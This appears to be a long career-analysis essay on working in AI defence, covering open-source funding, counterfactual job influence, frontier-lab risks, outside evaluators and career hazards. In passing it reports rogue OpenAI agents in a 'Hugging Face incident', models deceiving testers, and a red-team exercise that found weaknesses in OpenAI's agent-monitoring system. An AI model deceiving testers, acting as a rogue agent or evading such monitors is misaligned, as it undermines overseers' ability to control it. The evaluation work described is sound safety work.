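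Tidelift had an interest in showing that maintainers need paying, and it didn't survey a random sample. Still, its finding that most maintainers are unpaid fits well with how little money is available. The Open Source Pledge, which the software company Sentry started in 2024, asks companies to give maintainers $2,000 a year for each developer they employ. Companies have paid $7.2 million so far, according to the pledge's organiser, Vlad Miricioiu, in RedMonk's *Vlad Miricioiu on the Software Stewardship Lab* (2026). Gooding quotes Andrew Nesbitt's estimate that about 10,000 people maintain the packages that account for most open-source use. Split equally among them over two years, the $7.2 million would be $360 a year each.

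Sentry is giving $1 million this year, up from $750,000, according to Linuxiac's *Sentry Pledges $1 Million to Open Source Maintainers* (2026). Nearly half goes through a service that identifies the software a company relies on and divides the money among its maintainers. Another $305,000 goes to foundations, including $45,000 to the PHP Foundation. Projects such as the video software FFmpeg get $5,000 each, enough for 100 hours of work at ESLint's lower rate.

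Companies that want to pay don't always know whom to pay. Miricioiu found that lists of the software a company depends on have many gaps, partly because programs can contain other people's compiled code with no record of it. The maintainers of these unlisted components may be the least likely to receive anything, although a flaw in their code can do as much harm. Sentry has started working with researchers to find and fund some of these maintainers.

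Even a well-known project can afford little paid work. ESLint spent about $171,000 on maintenance and development in 2025, enough for 2,100 to 3,400 hours at its own rates, or one to two people working full-time (ESLint, 2026). Its total spending exceeded its income by nearly $58,000, which it covered from reserves.

Until November 2026 ESLint also paid outsiders for useful contributions, from code to answering other users' questions. ESLint's *Retiring the contributor pool* (2026) gives the amounts:

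| Year | Paid to outside contributors |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $7,900 |
| 2023 | $4,500 |
| 2024 | $14,100 |
| 2025 | $24,680 |

The payments were never enough to live on, but they encouraged people to come back, and some eventually joined the regular team. The project ended the payments because of AI-generated contributions, not the cost. It had decided not to pay for contributions made mainly by AI, and ESLint's *AI policy* applies this rule to team members too. As models improved, the team found it harder to tell which pull requests a person had written, and some contributors did not disclose their use of AI. Others began checking the monthly payment reports and privately warning the team about suspected AI accounts. By the end, AI-generated pull requests dominated the project, and the team was tired of investigating them.

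curl's decision to stop paying for vulnerability reports had a similar cause. Any project that pays a stranger for each contribution now gives people a reason to send it AI output, and then has to spend time judging what it receives. A monthly payment to a maintainer whom the project already trusts largely avoids this problem, and it is also what most maintainers in Tidelift's survey wanted. It does nothing for newcomers, though, who will probably have to work unpaid for longer before anyone offers them money.

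### The case for public funding

The emergency over PHP's flaws in October led to new calls for funding. In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, Quintin (2026), who works at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that open source needs more money and more people, and that corporations should contribute both. Quintin describes PHP as depending on a few volunteers in their free time, which is slightly exaggerated, since a foundation pays some of them.

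Companies have a weak incentive to solve this problem on their own, because a company that pays for a safer PHP bears the whole cost while every other company that uses PHP benefits for free. Governments can spread the cost by paying for maintenance out of taxes, as they do for roads. Germany already does this on a modest scale through its Sovereign Tech Agency, which pays for work on widely used open-source software.

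Governments could afford these sums. Paying $100,000 a year to each of the 10,000 people in Nesbitt's estimate would cost $1 billion a year, about as much as Coefficient Giving's teams expected to give in AI grants in 2026. The cost would probably be lower, because employers already pay some of these people for this work and others wouldn't want to do it full-time. Companies with a total of 500,000 developers would have to join the Open Source Pledge and pay in full to raise $1 billion a year.

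In Tidelift's survey, 52% of paid maintainers said being paid made them better able to respond to security problems, and 45% said it gave them more time to fix vulnerabilities. The real effect could be smaller, because these are self-reports and projects that attract money may have been better run to begin with.

The main difficulty is getting the money to the right people. Government agencies, like companies, have trouble finding hidden components, and one-off grants would not give maintainers the steady income they want. Miricioiu says it has also been hard for US charities to convince the tax authorities that writing and maintaining open-source software is a charitable purpose, which is one reason foundations have often paid for other things. For now, an engineer who wants to maintain software full-time usually needs an employer who will pay for it or enough savings to do without a salary.

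## Influence: what each path changes that would not have happened anyway

A high salary doesn't prove that an engineer's work makes a difference, because an employer offering $400,000 a year can usually find somebody else to do the job. A simple formula estimates a worker's counterfactual influence, the difference that this person in particular makes:

influence = A − B + C

A is what the worker contributes. B is what someone else would have contributed in the job if the worker had not taken it. C is what that other person adds by doing something else.

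### Three jobs compared

The numbers in this example are invented. One unit is the useful defence work that an average engineer does in a month.

| Work | A | B | C | Influence over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety job at a frontier lab with many strong applicants | 10 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Job at a nonprofit that struggles to hire | 8 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Reviving an abandoned open-source tool, ten hours a week | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 2.7 |

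The lab's second choice would have been nearly as good as the engineer it hired, so most of the engineer's influence comes from the runner-up taking a job with an outside evaluator instead. It is easy to overstate this influence by counting all 7 units of work the runner-up does there. The evaluator would otherwise have hired someone who did 4 units and who now works for a bank, so the gain is 3 units.

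The nonprofit had only a one-in-four chance of finding anyone else. That person would have contributed 6 units there and can now contribute 2 elsewhere, which gives expected values of 1.5 and 0.5 units. There was a 10% chance that an equally good volunteer would have taken over the abandoned tool.

The volunteer works about a quarter of a full-time employee's hours, so the tool has more influence per hour of work than either job. But this depends on the tool's users having no good alternative. If they could have switched to another program and kept 2.5 of the 3 units of benefit, the volunteer's influence would be at most 0.5 units.

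### Where the formula breaks down

Applicants rarely find out who came second, so they have to guess B. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated August 2024) disputes the common assumption that a lab could replace them with someone almost as good. A job offer is some evidence that the candidate is better than the next one. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that labs are short of talent. If so, an extra good applicant may simply add to the work done. If the lab in the example would have hired both candidates, B and C are zero and the engineer's influence is 10 units instead of 4.

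The formula also treats each decision as if nobody else were making the same one. Suppose a lab has ten posts and fifty good candidates. If one candidate refuses to apply, the lab loses almost nothing, but if 45 refuse, it can fill only half the posts. Each of the 45 might have concluded from the formula that refusing was pointless. For this reason, some critics want safety organisations to stop recommending lab jobs altogether instead of leaving the choice to each applicant.

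The formula is least reliable when people dispute whether the work does any good. Suppose the safety job at the lab is harmful because it helps the company release dangerous models sooner. A is then −10 and B is −9. The result is −10 + 9 + 3 = 2, which still favours taking the job because that moves the runner-up into useful work. 80,000 Hours responds that common-sense morality gives people a strong reason not to do harmful work themselves, even if someone else would do it.

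If the lab would otherwise have left the post empty, the engineer's influence is 10 or −10. The harder an engineer is to replace, the more it matters whether the lab's work is good or bad.

### Do frontier labs make AI more dangerous?

The usual argument against joining a frontier lab is that labs speed up the arrival of dangerous AI, that each employee adds to this, and that employees have too little influence inside the company to make up for it.

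Many people who recommend some lab jobs accept much of the first claim. 80,000 Hours thinks the vast majority of jobs at these companies probably speed up progress towards AI that could transform the world, which leaves less time to make it safe. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

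One reply is that a careful lab can do things outsiders can't, such as testing safety methods on the most advanced models and setting an example for its competitors. 80,000 Hours points to Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy, which ties safeguards to a model's abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within about a year.

Another reply is that slower progress today could mean faster progress later. If researchers pause while the world keeps building computer chips, they may leap ahead suddenly when they resume, because they will have far more computing power. People in the field call this a hardware overhang. Critics answer that the labs' own orders are a large part of why chipmakers are expanding. That seems right, and it weakens the argument a good deal but doesn't refute it, because other buyers want chips too.

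Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 2025 after nearly seven years to help Anthropic write the document that describes how Claude should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he says he expects the company to do more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He also says a fair comparison has to include what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, which is the C in the formula applied to a whole company.

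Carlsmith sees a double-digit percentage chance that AI destroys humanity's future, and thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He says that in a wiser world, nobody would let any of these companies try it yet. A commenter on his essay found it incredible that someone could make such a full case against working at Anthropic and then conclude in favour of it. Another replied that Carlsmith simply disagreed about how strong the objections were.

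Carlsmith's position is consistent, because a person can want an activity banned and still believe that things would get worse if the most careful participant left before a ban was in place. But staying helps only if the careful participant behaves differently from the others when it matters, and Carlsmith is wary of relying on Anthropic to act well when doing so would significantly hurt its business. The company has since sold shares to the public, which probably makes such sacrifices harder.

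### Does one more employee add to the danger?

The effect of taking a job at an AI company depends heavily on the role. 80,000 Hours advises against work that mainly speeds up progress towards transformative AI. It recommends avoiding jobs in product development, marketing, fundraising and operations, as well as research on more powerful models, unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leaders. It is much more favourable to safety research and security. It guesses that protecting a powerful model from theft helps regardless of how responsible the company is.

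Critics reply that labs use safety research to make better products. Their standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give more of the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make AI follow human intentions, and it turned language models into chatbots that millions of people wanted to use. 80,000 Hours agrees that the method arguably sped up the whole field, but guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk overall. The critics also think a lab can use its safety team to excuse building the next model.

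Nobody has a good way to measure these effects. The objection probably applies less to work that does little to improve a product, such as securing model weights or showing that a model deceives its testers. 80,000 Hours also distinguished training larger models from improving existing ones, and thought the second was less likely to speed up AI development. Labs have since made large gains by training existing models further, so this distinction is no longer very reassuring.

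Some people argue that one more employee makes too little difference to matter. An adviser whom 80,000 Hours quotes anonymously noted that NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, had about 6,000 authors in 2021. One more researcher would increase the field by a 6,000th, while the experience might help that person contribute much more to safety later. 80,000 Hours finds some merit in this argument but is wary of it, because people could use the same reasoning to justify unethical work. The estimate also holds only for an average researcher, and an engineer at a leading lab may have far more effect than most of the 6,000. Even a 6,000th of a large enough harm may be more than one person can make up for.

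It isn't clear how AI-written code changes the difference an extra engineer makes. If Claude writes most of the code, an extra engineer may be less important to Anthropic. But if each engineer directs several AI agents, adding one could speed up the company more than before.

Carlsmith accepts that employees roughly strengthen whatever their institution is doing, but he thinks a particular person's work can do good even at an organisation that does harm overall. He gives the safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez as examples of people at Anthropic whose work seems worthwhile to him. This is a sensible reason to judge jobs one by one, though people tend to think well of a job they already want.

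### Can employees change what a lab does?

Critics who doubt the value of whistleblowing point out that labs reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, so a new engineer may never see the evidence that would justify raising the alarm. An employee can usually blow the whistle only once, because the company will keep that person away from sensitive work afterwards. If danger grows gradually, there may never be an obvious moment to act, and an employee who waits for conclusive proof may wait too long.

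80,000 Hours says the hope of changing a lab's culture or decisions should be a bonus and probably not a big reason to join. Speaking up often makes no difference and can backfire, though it works better for employees who are very good at their jobs.

OpenAI's history supports both sides to some extent. In autumn 2023 its nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly being dishonest. Employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned and replaced the board. In spring 2024 several senior safety researchers resigned over a lack of support. OpenAI had publicly promised their team 20% of its computing power but reportedly didn't provide it, and it dissolved the team after they left. Employees can change a lab's course if enough of them act together, but in 2023 they overruled the board that was supposed to restrain the company. The few who resigned on safety grounds had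 much less visible effect.

Carlsmith argues that labs are well placed to help slow AI down, for example by publishing credible evidence of danger or supporting regulation, so people who want a slowdown may be useful inside them. He also thinks he is unusually well suited to his job. He raises a serious objection to working on AI systems' instructions, which is that most of the danger comes from systems that disobey them, and better instructions won't help with those. He replies that even an obedient system could cause a catastrophe if its instructions were badly chosen, and that instructions also affect other dangers, such as misuse by people seeking power.

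Carlsmith had studied these questions for years, so Anthropic might well have struggled to find an equivalent person. Few software engineers would be as hard to replace in the job they are applying for. Most can't expect much say over the company, so they have to rely on the direct value of their work to make a difference.

### A rare post outside or one more inside

Carlsmith also worries that Anthropic already employs too much of the safety field's talent. When so many researchers share an employer, they may think alike or become reluctant to criticise it, and a mistake by the company affects a large part of the field. He joined anyway because he thought Anthropic was a notably better place for him to do this specific job.

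For a senior researcher, a hard-to-fill post outside the labs can matter more than another post inside them. A lab with a hundred safety researchers can probably find many people nearly as good as its next hire. A government institute looking for someone to lead its testing may have only two or three suitable candidates, and it can't match the labs' pay. Without a leader, it may also be unable to supervise junior staff it could otherwise hire. Labs do have stronger models, more computing power and better information, so a researcher whose project depends on these may still achieve more there.

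Outside organisations can also draw people away from useful work. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, argued in an online discussion that METR had taken very little experienced technical talent from the rest of the field, since only two or three of its staff had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining. A critic named 14 METR employees, including Barnes, and said they had long been part of the AI safety community and would probably have worked on something related otherwise. Barnes answered that most of them had never held a full-time technical safety job, and for contrast listed about 30 people at Anthropic who each had several years of technical safety experience.

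Barnes and the critic agreed that METR had taken less talent than Anthropic, but Barnes asked what people had done before, while the critic asked what they would have done instead. The critic's question is the right one for measuring counterfactual influence, because a graduate with no previous job might otherwise have gone to another safety group, and an experienced safety researcher might have left the field. Barnes's figures are still useful evidence that METR trained or recruited many people who weren't already doing the same work elsewhere.

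### What the employees' letter achieved

The largest recent attempt by lab employees to influence AI policy was *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. It did not ask any company to slow down immediately. According to The Decoder, its main argument was that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

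The copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Some very senior people signed under their own names, however, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). By early August the list had 1,324 signatories (Willison, 2026).

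OpenAI responded with its own statement, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It agreed that the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and said it hoped to contribute to work on this led by the US government. In September Amodei promised outside evaluators continuing access to Anthropic, and Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent evaluators or auditors.

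It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without the letter. Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, almost eight weeks before the letter. On 21 July OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face incident, which alarmed people inside and outside the labs. Amodei could also have made his September promise without signing the letter in July. The letter probably contributed by showing that employees of rival companies agreed, which no single company could have shown. That may have made it easier for OpenAI to support the idea publicly.

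An ordinary engineer who adds one signature to a list of more than a thousand changes very little, though signing is quick. The people who wrote the letter and persuaded others to sign probably had much more influence.

### What outside evaluators have changed

The evidence for the influence of outside evaluators is more direct. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research tested the system OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents for signs of misalignment. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the two had access to OpenAI's code and internal documents and interviewed about a dozen staff. They found several weaknesses that OpenAI had not known about and gave the company a 61-page report.

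Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, although METR has not checked this. The testers had also found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI announced that it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

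This was a lot for two people to achieve in three weeks. Not all of it was their doing, because OpenAI was already changing the system when they started and had a strong reason to do so after the Hugging Face incident. But they found weaknesses that OpenAI's own staff had missed, and the company couldn't fix those until someone found them.

METR's work on Anthropic has so far produced published judgements more than visible changes. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, but called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A second assessment followed in November, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

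The labs set different terms for each of these projects:

| METR's work | What METR could see | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring | Code, documents and settings, plus interviews | A published account; the 61-page report stayed internal |
| Anthropic's report on misalignment | Only the company's internal risk report | The whole review, though Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it |
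| AI's effect on Anthropic's research | Extensive private data | METR's main conclusions, without most of the evidence it found most informative |

In the last case, Anthropic removed the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, and METR was allowed to disclose that important evidence was missing and describe much of it. But readers still have to trust METR's conclusion. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

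Access can also be too short. When METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI first gave it two days on site, then invited it back twice to review more data and run further experiments that hadn't been possible on the first visit.

The newest arrangement gives evaluators more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced in October 2026 that a METR team would have access similar to employees'. METR will publish its results, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the reports. The company says evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially.

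A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that such a scheme would be no real check, because METR's staff have close social ties to people at the labs, there are too few of them, and Anthropic can end their authority whenever it likes. Gyges says an accountant with comparable personal ties to a company would probably have to refuse to audit it.

The point about authority is the most serious. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. The concern about numbers is also fair, since Anthropic has roughly 150 times as many staff as METR. The evidence on independence is more favourable to METR, which has publicly disagreed with Anthropic on important points. METR also discloses its social ties, though those ties remain.

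Still, METR can have influence without being able to stop anything. The OpenAI exercise led to fixes because the company wanted to know about its weaknesses. An evaluator is likely to achieve much less when a lab already knows about a problem and has decided to accept it. Its main power then is to tell the public, and redactions limit that too.

An engineer at METR shares the credit for all this with colleagues. The founder's influence is larger but harder to estimate. Suppose an evaluation group contributes 10 units of work a month and somebody else would have started a similar one 18 months later. The founder brought forward 180 units, but if the staff would have contributed 7 units a month elsewhere during that time, the gain is only 54. A founder who recruits people from outside AI defence therefore adds more than one who hires them from other safety groups. A company's influence also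 depends on whether customers will pay for what actually reduces risk.

### What the use of open-source tools can show

An open-source tool can influence organisations its developers have never met. METR, for example, runs its tests with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's tool. Serious evaluators and governments have usually compared the alternatives before they adopt a tool, so their adoption is good evidence that it is useful.

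METR's move to Inspect is weaker evidence of counterfactual influence, because METR already had its own evaluation platform, Vivaria. Without Inspect, METR would still have tested models, but its engineers would have spent more time maintaining their own software, and other groups would have found it harder to reuse METR's tests. For a small group that couldn't have built a platform, Inspect may have made testing possible.

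Download counts are a poor measure of who uses a tool. If a startup's automated system reinstalls a tool every time a programmer changes the code, 50 times a day, that one startup produces 18,250 downloads a year. A frontier lab might download the same tool once, keep a copy on its own servers and use it to test every new model, yet add only one download to the count. Other downloads happen only because a different program includes the tool, and the people who install that program may never use the tool itself.

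Even an accurate count of garak's users would not show what they did with the results. One company might run garak, find that its chatbot leaks private data, and release the chatbot anyway, while another might delay the release for a month to fix the problem. Attackers can also download garak and use it to find vulnerable chatbots.

Maintainers could gauge their influence by asking a few known users what they would do if the tool disappeared, and whether its results have ever changed a decision. If users would switch to something else within a week, the tool is convenient but easy to replace. If a government team says it would have to stop testing for six months, a volunteer who keeps the tool working has a lot of influence, even if few people download it.

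An individual contributor's influence is usually much smaller than the tool's, because most of the tool would exist without them. It also depends on the kind of contribution. A volunteer who correctly assesses and fixes flaws that have been waiting for weeks is harder to replace than one who uses a popular AI model to find a flaw in curl that someone else might have found a few days later.

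## Career risk: what can go wrong on each path

An engineer who works on AI defence can lose their work, the freedom to speak about it, their reputation or legal safety, and the value of their skills. The greatest risk depends on the path. An engineer at a profitable lab may have a secure income but little freedom to criticise the company. A volunteer can say almost anything but has no employer to pay for a lawyer.

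### Losing the work

Companies have often closed or broken up teams that worked on AI safety or ethics. Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020. A reorganisation in 2022 cut it to about seven, and Microsoft laid them off in March 2023. Meta split up its Responsible AI team later that year and moved most of the members into work on its generative AI products. OpenAI dissolved three such teams in under two years, starting in May 2024 with the one it had promised 20% of its computing power. It then dissolved AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026.

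Few members of these teams ended up out of work. The companies usually moved them to other teams, unless they had already chosen to leave. But they lost the project, which matters most to people who had doubts about working at a lab and joined only because of one particular team. Before accepting such a job, a candidate can ask what happened to the company's earlier safety teams and who could reassign this one.

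Dismissal is more serious for an engineer on a US work visa. Someone on an H-1B, the usual visa for software engineers, generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor. METR doesn't have to use the annual H-1B lottery, but most companies do, so an engineer who got a visa through METR may have to enter the lottery before joining a lab.

Government bodies rarely close suddenly, but ministers can change their purpose, as happened at the UK institute in 2025. They also have trouble keeping staff. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, cited this difficulty as one reason for donors to fund safety work (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

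Founders are more likely than employees to lose their jobs, since most startups fail and a nonprofit has to raise money again whenever a grant runs out. The evidence on what happens to them next is mixed. For *The Evaluation of Founder Failure and Success by Hiring Firms*, Botelho and Chang (2023) applied for 2,400 US software engineering jobs with invented CVs. Former founders got 43% fewer callbacks than other applicants. Founders of successful companies did even worse than founders of failed ones, so employers were probably worried more about whether a founder would fit in or stay than about competence.

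*Failing Just Fine* (Amornsiripanitch, Gompers and colleagues, 2022) used real CVs and found better outcomes for former founders. After leaving their companies, founders who had raised venture capital got jobs about three years more senior than those of comparable people, and even the failed founders did better than their peers. These founders had already impressed investors and could find jobs through people they knew, whereas the experiment's invented applicants had only a CV. AI defence employers rely heavily on personal recommendations, so a failed founder with good contacts in the field probably faces less career risk than the experiment suggests.

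A founder can also lose the job while the company survives. Suppose the board has two founders, two investors and one independent director. If the investors win over the independent director, they can dismiss the founder who runs the company. A founder whose 40% stake vests evenly over four years would keep 15% of the shares if dismissed after 18 months, unless their contract speeds up vesting after a dismissal. The new management could then sell the company's attack tools to customers the founder had turned away.

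Volunteers cannot be laid off, but they rely on other income and may have to stop volunteering if they lose their day job.

### Losing the freedom to speak

Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Piper (2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that people who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, and that people who signed couldn't mention that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he estimated the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Within days of Piper's article OpenAI said it had never taken back vested equity and never would, and it released most former employees from the promise.

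OpenAI could threaten employees in this way because many of them held most of their wealth in company shares they couldn't freely sell. An employee who has already sold their shares on a public market is much harder to threaten.

California has since given some lab employees legal protection. Older whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that their employer has broken the law, but much of what worries safety researchers is legal. SB 53, a state law on frontier AI that took effect on 1 January 2026, also covers reports of a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, which is roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting such a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, or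 use a contract to prevent the report. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on their response.

The protection has large gaps. It covers employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who works on billing and sees something alarming may not qualify. Someone who goes to a journalist can't rely on it, and neither can METR's staff, who work for a different employer.

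The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would extend protection nationwide and cover contractors and former employees. Congress also has three broader proposals to regulate frontier AI. None had become law by 4 December 2026, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. For now, an engineer deciding whether to report a danger should assume that only existing law applies, and ask a lawyer before copying any documents.

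In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic very publicly over fears that AI "could kill us all", and another of the company's safety specialists estimated the probability, according to The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*. Famous cases like these are little evidence of how many others stay silent. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun suspects that most lab staff do, because they fear the company's reaction, don't want to stand out, or aren't the type to post their views. He suggested a day on which staff at every lab would publish their views on when superintelligence might arrive, so that nobody had to go first. A commenter doubted that this would work, since even a rough estimate might reveal confidential information.

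Almost a quarter of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day withheld their names. That fits Braun's suspicion, although some of them may just value their privacy.

Moving to an outside evaluator may not bring more freedom. Another commenter on Braun's proposal argued that auditors need to be even more careful than lab employees, because labs have to trust auditors as a group before they will let any of them in. A founder who sells to labs has a commercial reason to be tactful. Volunteers have the most freedom, though they still have to keep unfixed vulnerabilities secret.

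### Legal trouble and reputation

Security research is legally risky because testing a system can look the same as breaking into it. In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access to a computer without authorisation. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research, but state prosecutors can still bring charges under state law, and companies can still sue.

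Security testers can be arrested even when they have a contract. In 2019 Iowa's court administration hired the security firm Coalfire to test its buildings, and sheriff's deputies arrested two Coalfire employees inside a courthouse at night. Coalfire paid their bail and defended them in public. Prosecutors dropped the charges, and the county later agreed to pay the two men $600,000. A volunteer would have had to find bail money and a lawyer without an employer's help.

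In 2021, a German freelancer looking into a fault for a client found a database password stored in plain text inside a program made by Modern Solution. He logged in with it and discovered that it gave access to the data of about 700,000 people. After he disclosed the problem, police searched his home, and in 2024 a court fined him €3,000 for unauthorised access. He wasn't a volunteer, but his case is a warning to volunteers because logging in to confirm the flaw was an offence even though the flaw was real.

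*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) points out that AI companies' terms of service often forbid the tests that would reveal a model's flaws, so researchers risk account suspension or legal action. It asks companies to promise not to punish good-faith research. Until a company does so, the risk depends heavily on where an engineer runs a test. Running garak against an open model on one's own computer is usually safe, but running it against a bank's live chatbot without permission may breach the bank's terms and possibly the law.

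Volunteers who only write and review code face much less legal risk. Open-source licences normally disclaim liability for faults, and the EU's new rules on product security and product liability largely exempt software developed outside a business. Volunteers' reputations are more exposed, because the project's history shows publicly who approved a harmful change, while an employee's mistake usually stays inside the company.

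Founders can normally lose only what they put into a company, since the company is liable for its own debts. But founders who personally guarantee a loan must repay it, and those who mislead investors can be sued themselves. Founders can also be liable for unpaid payroll tax. If a US company withholds $40,000 in tax from its employees' wages and the founder spends the money on servers to keep the company running for another month, the tax authorities can collect the whole sum from the founder. The same rule can apply to someone running a nonprofit.

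A bad reputation is also hard to escape in such a small field. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. A nonprofit founder who loses the trust of several of them may have few others to ask. Association with the funders can be a problem too. Berger told Smith that the effective altruism label "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point", though he defends the movement's goal.

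### When everyone's money depends on AI

AI defence will probably have plenty of money for the next year or two. Berger expects AI wealth to lead to about $40 billion a year in new giving, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* describes a worry that the money will arrive faster than anyone can use it.

The $40 billion figure comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* explains the calculation. The OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees would have about $370 billion for philanthropy between them. If they gave away 10% each year, that would be $37 billion. The money would be spread across all causes, including global health and animal welfare, so AI defence would get only part of it.

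Ransohoff notes that annual giving could approach $100 billion if the companies' valuations doubled and donors gave faster. But if valuations fell by 80%, the $370 billion would become $74 billion, and 10% of that is $7.4 billion a year. If nervous donors then gave only 5%, annual giving would be $3.7 billion, a tenth of the original $37 billion.

Large pledges don't remove this risk. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* (2026), and its co-founders have pledged most of their equity, but none of these pledges is for a fixed sum.

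Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely it is that the frontier labs' valuation or revenue will fall drastically, say by 80%, within two years. One of the about five knowledgeable people he consulted felt the chance was "not that low" and reported that Claude had estimated 10%. These are guesses from a small group in October, so the 10% is best treated as a reason to prepare rather than a forecast.

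Chen also suspects that the older donors are heavily exposed to AI. He names Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who made their fortunes from Skype and Facebook but have both invested in AI. Fortunes tied to AI can shrink quickly even while the industry is growing. *nightsky81's Shortform* (2026) relays a CNBC report that in July 2026 heavy losses forced a fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, to sell its listed shares. A foundation is less fragile than an investment fund, but it will still make fewer grants if its assets halve.

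Moving from a lab to a nonprofit may not spread an engineer's risk. Suppose an engineer leaves Anthropic, keeps her shares, and joins a nonprofit that Anthropic employees fund. She has a 10% chance of a crash in the shares and a 10% chance of losing her new job. A crash would also hurt the nonprofit's donors. If it raised her chance of losing the job to 50%, the chance of both happening would be 5%, compared with 1% if the two risks were unrelated. She could reduce the risk by selling some of her shares or by joining an organisation whose money comes from elsewhere.

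| Who pays the engineer | What a fall in AI valuations would do |
|---|---|
| Frontier lab | Cut the value of equity, and possibly jobs |
| Nonprofit with lab employees as donors | Cut donations, perhaps after a delay |
| METR, which takes no money from labs or their staff | Less direct harm, but more competition for the remaining donors |
| Startup that sells to labs | Cut customers' budgets and investors' interest at the same time |
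| Security firm with banks as customers | Little direct harm, unless the wider economy suffers |
| Government institute | Little direct harm, though politicians may lose interest |

An applicant to a nonprofit can ask how many months of spending it has in the bank, whether donors have paid their grants or only promised them, and how much of its income comes from people who made their money from AI. The answers matter more than the size of the latest grant. For example, Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood Research $36 million in November 2025, which could fund a small organisation for years if most of the money has already arrived.

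TNW argues that independent scrutiny of labs now depends on the labs' valuations, and that funding for it would shrink just when the case for scrutiny was strongest. Whether the case would be strongest then depends on why valuations fell. If they fell after a disaster, scrutiny would matter more. If they fell because AI progress had stalled, the gravest dangers would be less urgent, and one of Chen's commenters suggested that funding might be worth much less in that world. Even then, criminals would still have today's models, so work against fraud and cyberattacks would remain useful. Chen also mentions that the government could shut down Anthropic in favour of a competitor. Anthropic's donors would then lose their money while AI development continued.

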